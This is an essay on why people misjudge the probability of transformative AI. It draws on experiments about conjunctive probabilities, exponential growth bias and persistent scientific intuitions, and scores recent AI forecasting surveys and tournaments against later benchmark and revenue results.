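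When the events are mechanical, people's probability judgments can be checked against correct answers. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people three spinners and asked for the probability that all three would stop in the black. In his example, the separate probabilities were about 60%, 35% and 71%, so the answer was 15%. Fewer than half of his respondents consistently judged the combination to be no more likely than its least likely part. Those who did still overestimated the smallest probabilities. Fischhoff also cites an earlier experiment in which people were much keener to bet on four events all happening than on a single event with the same overall probability. This is like preferring a bet on four heads in a row to a bet on a single one-in-sixteen chance.

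He suggests that people make such mistakes because a coherent story is persuasive and one weak link is easy to miss among several strong ones. He also suggests that they underestimate how quickly the probability falls as steps are added, even when each step is likely, and that their estimates stay too close to the probability of the first step.

### Events nobody has pictured and events pictured in detail

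Robin Hanson asked on Overcoming Bias whether people over- or underestimate scenarios that are easy to imagine. People tend to overestimate the probability of a particular story they have pictured in detail, and to underestimate the probability of a broad event when they haven't thought of most of the ways it could happen. They could make both mistakes about transformative AI. A sceptic may underestimate its probability because she can't think of how it would come about, while an enthusiast may overestimate the probability of the one version he has read about.

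Previous experience can also limit what people imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite research on flood plain residents, who tended to treat the largest flood in recent memory as the largest they needed to worry about. The geographer Robert Kates blamed an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Someone whose idea of a technological revolution is the smartphone may likewise not expect a much larger change from AI.

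Slovic and colleagues conclude that discussing an improbable hazard may make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. In the 1970s, for example, biologists warned that new organisms created with recombinant DNA might escape from the laboratory. The frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and people discussing the dangers often forgot that they were hypothetical. Leaders in the field soon regretted raising the matter. Transformative AI could likewise come to seem riskier as it becomes a common subject of films and news stories.

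A forecaster's estimate can also depend on how they divide up the question. If there are seven independent ways for AI to become transformative and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If instead AI must pass seven independent obstacles and has a 90% chance of passing each, the chance that it passes them all is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Yudkowsky notes that people usually underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen and overestimate the chance that all of them will. The first mistake would make transformative AI seem too unlikely, and the second would make it seem too likely.

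Dividing the question into more steps doesn't necessarily help. A sceptic who splits the path to transformative AI into a hundred steps, and refuses on principle to give any step more than 99%, will put the overall probability below 37% however strong the evidence is.

The experiments can't show which mistake is larger for transformative AI. Most of them used familiar things, such as elections, diseases, cars and meetings with friends, and many of the participants were students. The election and fault tree studies showed that changing the task or wording changed people's estimates, but they didn't show whether the original estimates were too high or too low. Other experiments used events with known probabilities, such as spinners and dice, but those events were nothing like a new technology.

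Imagining can improve judgement when reliable figures accompany it. In research published in 2021, Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues found that combining facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of risk during the Covid-19 pandemic (MCAB Lab, *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*). The researchers could check people's answers against infection data, but a forecaster who imagines transformative AI has no such data to check her estimate against.

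## Experiments on exponential growth and counter-intuitive science

In most of the experiments on imagination, every group had the same facts, so the results can't show what extra knowledge would do. Psychologists who study exponential growth and scientific intuitions have tested the effect of knowledge by giving people facts or concepts they seemed to lack, and by comparing beginners with experts.

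### Underestimating exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on it, which Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran in 1975. Participants saw an index of air pollution that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1970 to 1974, and guessed what it would reach in 1979 if nothing stopped the trend. The correct answer was about 25,000. In some versions of the task, 90% of people guessed less than half of that, and two thirds guessed less than a tenth. They did no better when they saw the index as a curve, or when they estimated each of the five years in turn.

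Wagenaar and Sagaria also worked out how much of the growth people take into account. A quantity that follows *y* = e^(*bx*) is multiplied by e^*b* every year. People extrapolate as if the multiplier were αe^(β*b*), where α and β would both be 1 for a perfect forecaster. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. The pollution index, with a *b* of 1, grows about 2.7-fold a year. Someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would expect it to grow only 1.22-fold a year and reach about 400 in 1979. Adding the last year's rise, 93, five more times would give 613, which is closer to the correct value.

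Hanjo Hamann pointed out in 2022 that the experiment's numbers did not quite follow an exponential curve and that air pollution need not grow exponentially, so participants could reasonably have assumed that its growth would slow down. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but think that the many later studies establish the bias anyway.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, left less room for that excuse, because they stated the growth rate. During the Swiss lockdown of March 2020, they asked students to imagine a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day. How many cases would there be in 30 days? A straight-line forecast adds 26% of the original 974, or 253 cases, every day. A constant-percentage forecast adds 26% of the latest total:

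- Straight line: 974 + 30 × 253 ≈ 8,600
- Constant percentage: 974 × 1.26^30 ≈ 1,000,000

The median answer was 15,000. The typical student seems to have allowed for some compounding, but far too little. The mistake matters much less when growth is slow. At 9% a day, the correct answer is about 13,000 and a straight-line forecast gives 3,600, which is too low by a factor of 3.6 instead of 117.

Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked people to describe their thoughts while they estimated exponential growth. About a third simply multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods. Others did the same and then added something for compounding, often too little, and some made more or less arbitrary guesses.

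*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with stronger exponential growth bias borrow more, save less and prefer shorter maturities, even after controlling for many other household differences. These correlations don't prove that the bias causes these choices. The more biased households also use financial advice more and benefit more from it, which suggests that people who can't do the calculations may still decide well by relying on someone who can.

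### What reduces the error

In the second half of March 2020, when Covid-19 cases were growing exponentially and doubling about every three days, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three experiments with Americans, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). They first asked people to guess the number of cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

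Lammers and colleagues then gave a new group a three-sentence instruction before the same kind of task. It warned that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and said that cases were doubling every three days. The group's guesses improved, though the guesses still fell short, and the group supported social distancing more than people who had not read it. Because the instruction combined a fact with a warning, the improvement doesn't show whether people had lacked knowledge or failed to use it.

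The last experiment separates these possibilities better. Everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Some first had to estimate the number at four points along the way, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who answered in one go. Both groups had the same facts, so the people who answered in one go were mostly making a reasoning error, like the sister at the lily pond.

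Schonger and Sele also gave people equivalent information in different forms and found large differences in their answers. They stated the growth as either a daily percentage or a doubling time, and asked either how many cases there would be after 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million.

| Growth stated as | Question | Students who underestimated the growth | Median answer | Correct answer |
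|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | 90% | 15,000 | About 1 million |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | 67% | 256,000 | About 1 million |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 42% | 30 | 30 |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 21% | 30 | 30 |

When the question asked for a time, about half of the students underestimated the growth, as would happen if guesses scattered evenly around the truth, so by this measure they showed no bias. The doubling time probably helps because it makes the arithmetic manageable. Thirty days is ten doublings, which multiply a number by about a thousand.

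Schonger and Sele asked the students how they thought other people had answered, and found that even those who were aware of the bias drastically underestimated the growth themselves. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, tested German students in November 2020. Despite most of a year of pandemic news coverage, the students' bias was about as strong as the one Lammers and colleagues had found in March. A simple educational intervention reduced the bias.

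Effort and calculation tools have done little to improve people's estimates of exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir describe a study in which prizes made people spend longer on their estimates without making them more accurate, and another in which raising the top reward from $15 to $75 had no effect. In a third, people required to calculate their answers, with a calculator or on paper, did no better than people forbidden to. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* offers the explanation that a calculator can fix arithmetic errors but not a misunderstanding of how the quantity grows. Participants in that study also strongly overestimated their own accuracy, so they had little reason to look for help.

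Changing the presentation has worked better. Timmers and Wagenaar presented growth as a decreasing series, just as population growth can be described by the falling number of square miles per person. Students saw numbers such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, for which the correct forecast five years ahead is 3. The median β rose from about 0.20 to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students got the answers about right.

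People also extrapolate exponential growth better from fewer numbers. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* explains that people consistently underestimate the growth factor, and that more observations do not correct this. In Teichman and Zamir's example, people forecast better from 3, 20, 148 than from 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 over the same period, because the jumps look more dramatic. If the same is true of AI, someone who tries every new model may expect less progress over the next few years than someone who tries one every two years.

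A logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, turns exponential growth into a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a pandemic-era experiment with 122 participants, found the worst underestimates on ordinary scales, while some forecasts on logarithmic scales were close to the truth. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one, and they found the logarithmic graph harder to read. Charts of AI progress often use logarithmic scales, so their readers may well overestimate growth.

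Practice with quick feedback works best. Andrew Mackinnon and Alexander Wearing had people predict the next value of a series 100 times and told them the right answer after each attempt. Their predictions became very accurate. When people had to predict two values ahead before hearing the answers, their errors were still small but about ten times as large. Israelis who had lived through very high inflation also estimated its growth better than Canadians did. Nobody can practise this way on transformative AI, but people can practise on shorter AI trends.

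### Mathematical training

Training reduces the tendency to underestimate exponential growth but doesn't eliminate it. In Christandl and Fetchenhauer's study, economics and business students who had taken relevant courses still underestimated it, though by less than other students. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on graphs and found that those who knew more mathematics were less biased. Results for education in general are mixed. One large survey found no relation between bias and schooling, while another study found less bias among people with higher education or a higher IQ.

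In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with more mathematical education did no better than the others before a short lesson, but they learned more from it. Their education had apparently given them concepts they could use once somebody reminded them to.

The effects of lessons also fade. Teichman and Zamir cite a meta-analysis of 201 results, which found that financial education may influence immediate decisions but has almost no effect in the long run. A lecture on exponential growth might therefore change what an audience thinks about AI that evening but make little difference a year later.

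These experiments mostly measured quick estimates, sometimes with calculators forbidden. Anyone who knows the formula and uses it will get a million cases, not 15,000. AI researchers work with exponential curves all the time, but they may still react to a forecast without stopping to calculate. Missing knowledge better explains the mistakes of members of the public who don't know what to calculate.

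### Intuitions that survive scientific training

Before they study science, children develop their own theories of nature, such as that the sun goes round the Earth. In *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked what happens to these theories when people learn better ones. In their 2012 study, which Scientific American describes, 150 college students judged 200 statements about subjects such as astronomy, evolution and genetics. The scientific and intuitive answers were the same for half of the statements and different for the rest. For example, "the moon revolves around the Earth" is true on both views, while "the Earth revolves around the sun" is scientifically true but contradicts what people see in the sky.

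The students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, give the example that people find it harder to confirm that bubbles have weight than that bricks do. If learning had erased the intuitive theory, people should find both kinds of statement equally easy to verify. Shtulman and Valcarcel therefore inferred that the old theory survives and that people have to suppress it each time.

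The conflict does not seem to disappear even decades after people learn the scientific theory. Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington compared 104 adults averaging about 20 years old with 48 averaging 65, in ten fields from fractions to thermodynamics. The older adults were as accurate as the younger ones, but they too had trouble with the counter-intuitive statements, more than four decades after learning the science. Professional scientists were also slower on such statements. In 2013, Deborah Kelemen and colleagues found that making physical scientists answer quickly made them more likely to accept false explanations that give nature a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.

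A slow answer doesn't prove that someone is suppressing an earlier theory, because unusual examples also slow people down. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, though hardly anyone grows up believing that penguins are not birds. Bubbles are unusual examples of things with weight, so some of the delay may come from unfamiliarity. Shtulman and his colleagues matched the statements closely to reduce this problem, but a counter-intuitive idea is almost bound to be less familiar than an intuitive one. The mistakes scientists made under time pressure are stronger evidence of suppressed theories, because the scientists accepted explanations they would have rejected with more time.

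An intuition that persists after people learn the science matters less when they have longer to think. An astronomer may hesitate for a moment over whether the Earth moves, but she still predicts eclipses correctly. Likewise, someone who has learned all the ideas behind transformative AI may still feel that it is absurd, as Karnofsky did at first, but give it a high probability after working through the argument. The feeling alone doesn't show that someone lacks background knowledge.

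Astronomers know that the Earth goes round the sun, so they can call the opposite intuition a mistake, but nobody has established that transformative AI will arrive by any particular date. An expert who still feels that a forecast is wrong may have a leftover intuition, or she may have noticed a weakness in the argument that she can't yet put into words.

People misjudge exponential growth and counter-intuitive science partly because they lack background knowledge and partly because they reason badly. Knowledge makes them more accurate, but even those who have it still make the old mistakes when they answer quickly or in one step. If doubts about AI work the same way, teaching people the background ideas would help, and getting them to work through a forecast step by step would help more.

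### When a cautious guess is sound

Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all real-world exponential processes eventually reach a limit, so a curve that levels off may be a better long-run model. If US coronavirus cases had kept doubling every three days from the 200,000 reached by the end of March 2020, they would have exceeded the country's population in 33 days. Participants who gave higher estimates in the study by Lammers and colleagues applied the doubling time more consistently, but this made their forecasts more accurate only while the doubling continued.

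The usual model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. If *r* is the growth rate at the start, *y* the present level and *K* the ceiling, the growth rate at any moment is

*r*(1 − *y*/*K*)

At a tenth of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 90% of its original rate, which is hard to tell from 100% in noisy data. At half the ceiling, the rate has halved. This is the inflection point, after which each period adds less than the one before.

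Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it is 31, while pure doubling would give 32. After ten years it is about 506. An exponential forecast would give 1,024, which is too high by a factor of two, but a straight-line forecast that adds 1 every year would give 11, which is too low by a factor of 46. If the ceiling were only 20, the quantity would be just short of 20 after ten years, and the straight-line forecast would be much closer than the exponential one.

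The fact that growth always slows eventually doesn't justify a low forecast. A forecaster also needs some idea of where the ceiling is, which is hard to infer from an early stretch of the curve. She can check whether the percentage growth rate has already begun to fall, and she can look at what drives the growth. For AI, this means asking how much longer companies can keep increasing their spending on chips, electricity and research, and whether the same spending still buys as much progress. She also has to judge whether the ceiling is above or below the level at which AI would transform the world. If growth stopped just above that level, it would fall short of the enthusiasts' extrapolations but still bring about a new industrial revolution.

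Underestimating growth can also make people worse at predicting when it will stop. In another experiment, Wagenaar and Han Timmers had participants watch duckweed spread across a pond on a computer screen and predict when it would cover the whole surface. Their predictions were too late. Someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving may likewise think any limits are further away than they are.

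### "Exponential blindness" and AI

In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank, blames "exponential blindness" for people repeatedly underestimating AI progress. He compares those who dismissed language models in 2022 to beachgoers who carried on as usual when the sea drew back before a tsunami. The title contrasts empiricists, who presumably judge AI by what it can already do, with extrapolators, who judge it by where the trend leads.

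Hammond is referring to a trend from METR, which tests AI systems and measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. He says this length doubles every five to seven months. If it doubled every six months, starting from one-hour tasks today, AI systems would be able to complete 64-hour tasks in three years, compared with seven-hour tasks if it grew by an hour every six months.

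Hammond's main example of blindness is a paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who argued that METR's curve was an S-curve about to level off. On the day it came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the exponential trend. He evidently means *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. The researchers said they were showing how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth were, not offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

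The new models were strong evidence against an inflection point in the past. But Ge and colleagues had extrapolated from the same data using a different curve. Their mistake was the choice of curve, so a lesson on exponential growth would not have corrected it. Exponential blindness more plausibly explains why some people who saw what ChatGPT could do in 2022 assumed that later systems would be only slightly better. Even some of them may have had other reasons, such as doubting that good test results would carry over to useful work.

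Other writers also apply the bias to AI without testing it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) says people fail to grasp the danger partly because they extrapolate in a straight line. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". It extends a seven-month doubling time to get AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, though it adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence has no unit. The same is true of general capability, unlike task length, so someone who understands exponential growth perfectly could still not know what "5,000 times more capable" means.

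No published experiment seems to test exponential growth bias on AI trends, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could show all participants the same rising series, tell half that it describes bacteria in a dish and half that it describes the length of tasks AI can do, and ask everyone for a forecast. If both groups guessed equally far below the exponential curve, the bias would be a good explanation for low forecasts of AI. If only the AI group guessed low, they would have a more specific reason for expecting AI progress to slow, and researchers could ask them what it was.

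## How forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but several organisations have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress in recent years, and some can now be scored. The organisers chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, so the results don't have the selection problem of famous mistakes like Newcomb's. Some organisers also asked experts and outsiders the same questions, which helps to show whether knowing about AI improves forecasts.

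Most of the forecasts about AI were too low. They covered benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems), company revenue and a few public events. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of forecasts of transformative AI itself.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had proved accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The other 89 were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were good at forecasting the next few years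 had distinctive views about the rest of the century.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the four AI results that occurred. Three were results on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

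| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. If each group were a single forecaster, the superforecasters' average log score on these four questions would be 2.60 and the experts' 1.55, where lower is better. Yudkowsky's "I don't know", treated as a forecast of 50% on every question, would have scored 0.69, better than both groups. But it would have done very badly on the tournament's many questions about improbable disasters that didn't happen.

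In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned similar forecasts from superforecasters on a platform called Hypermind. They expected the best score on the MMLU benchmark to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it rose to 68%. That result came in around the time the tournament began, so any superforecaster in the tournament who looked it up had a reason to expect more progress.

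Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

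The experts' lead on AI looks less impressive when compared with their forecasts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which was 60 times the actual amount. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters didn't, or specialists may simply be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to be a field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

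### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people conducted from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most had heard about it through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so these people already took transformative AI seriously. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the respondents' forecasts with what happened.

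| Measure | Latest figure when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
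| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that the earlier group's forecast for the end of 2025 was out of date before 2025 began.

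The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Among the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, some stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at real cyberattacks. This second group may have understood the technology but misjudged what the companies would publish.

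Revenue was the biggest surprise. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Their starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that total gives only $19.2 billion. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain the mistake, because these respondents multiplied, as one should with exponential growth, instead of extrapolating in a straight line, but they chose too small a multiplier.

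Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this is the opposite of the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in practice.

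Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. If people expected transformative AI soon because they understood AI better, they should have scored higher than the later group. One reason they didn't is that people who expect a long wait don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. They may just think that benchmarks measure little of what a worker does.

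### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a much larger project, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The panel, usually called LEAP, gives a new survey each month to about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, some of them at leading AI companies. They disagree a great deal and are individually quite unsure, and each of these accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

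AI progress has already outpaced several of these forecasts. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

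A reader pointed out that this score came from a set of only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore added only two problems to those AI had already solved, which makes the jump look less dramatic. The experts' forecast of the score was still off by five years.

Something similar happened in the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

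The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Participants used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Levels 9 and 10 correspond roughly to transformative AI. In 2026, experts gave these two levels a combined probability of 35%, and superforecasters gave them just under a third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

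By then the superforecasters were no longer clearly more sceptical than the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts did. Their median date for when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, if that happens this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. This fits the idea that the superforecasters had lacked information about AI. But the progress itself may have changed their minds, and it would also have swayed someone who already knew all the arguments and found them weak.

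LEAP's most quoted early result came from a badly designed question. Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops new cures for cancer and outperforms any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

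One critic complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In it, AI would handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots in some homes would make coffee and load the dishwasher. Somebody who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no suitable option. A member of the LEAP team replied that participants only had to choose the scenario that fitted best, and that some people thought the slow one had already happened.

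The critic also noticed that the question was what percentage of the panel would choose each version in 2030, not how likely each version was. A forecaster who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and another who is 99% sure would both answer 30%, and neither would be giving a 30% chance of slow progress. The institute accepted this point and reworded the result as a forecast of how the panel will vote.

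More recent surveys have asked what would follow from rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. The next survey, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about benefits such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy. These answers show that the experts can imagine a very different world. Nobody can say yet whether the forecasts are accurate, and it will only ever be possible to check the ones for the kind of progress that occurs.

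### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow, in September 2026.

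A median of 2054 means that the typical researcher thought the milestone equally likely to come before or after that year, and so did not rule out an earlier date. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% probability over 30 years would imply about 2.3% a year, and 1 − 0.5^(2/30), or 4.5%, by the end of 2026. One such surprise would be only weak evidence that the forecasts were poor, but by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, which makes bad luck an unconvincing explanation.

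These researchers understood machine learning far better than most people do, and their forecast was one of the worst. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving about 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had answered. Metaculus also required the AI to work alone and the solution to be published in a journal, which should have made the date later.

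LEAP's experts had an easier task than the researchers because they could see at least another half year of progress. Even so, it is hard to identify a fact about AI that the researchers could have been missing. They may have known too little about how mathematicians find proofs, or they may have answered a question outside their daily work without much thought. A survey that records only dates can't distinguish between these explanations.

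Almost nobody predicted this kind of progress. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who did. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

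### Two mistakes by a well-informed forecaster

Todd's other forecasts are useful evidence because he had clearly heard the arguments. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. He joined LEAP that August and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his account AI reached 53% a year early.

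He now thinks his forecast that the leading companies' annualised revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. For three of the five formal forecasts he reviews, the result is within the range he gave. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

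Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

Todd may not have been mistaken to choose the midpoint between the two trends. Someone who thinks two trends are equally likely and wants to keep the average squared error low should choose the midpoint, even though it is certain to be wrong whichever trend holds. Whether Todd should have favoured the faster trend depends on how strong the evidence for it was at the time, when there were only a few months of it. Continuing to choose the midpoint after another year of fast progress would have been a clearer mistake, but he says he had stopped by the end of 2025.

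Todd also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Because the first rise looks tiny, it's easy to expect just another two points next time.

The reason is easier to see with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a score *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a score of 2% means odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. If the odds double every period, they are 0.0204 × 2^*n* after *n* periods. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a score. After one period the odds are 0.0408 and the score is 0.0408/1.0408, or 3.9%. A forecaster who extends that first step in a straight line adds 1.9 points each period.

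| Periods | Score if the odds double each time | Straight line from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 7 | 72% | 15% |
| 9 | 91% | 19% |

In one forecast, AI has nearly mastered the benchmark after nine periods, while in the other it still fails four problems out of five. The odds of success doubled every period, so progress did not speed up. The score follows an S-shaped logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

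FrontierMath followed this pattern only roughly. Scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025, which is about five doublings of the odds, and then to 94% in September 2026, which is another four and a half. But about four of the first five doublings came at once, with o3, and the odds only about doubled during the rest of 2025. Even a forecaster who understood odds would have had to guess how long each doubling would take.

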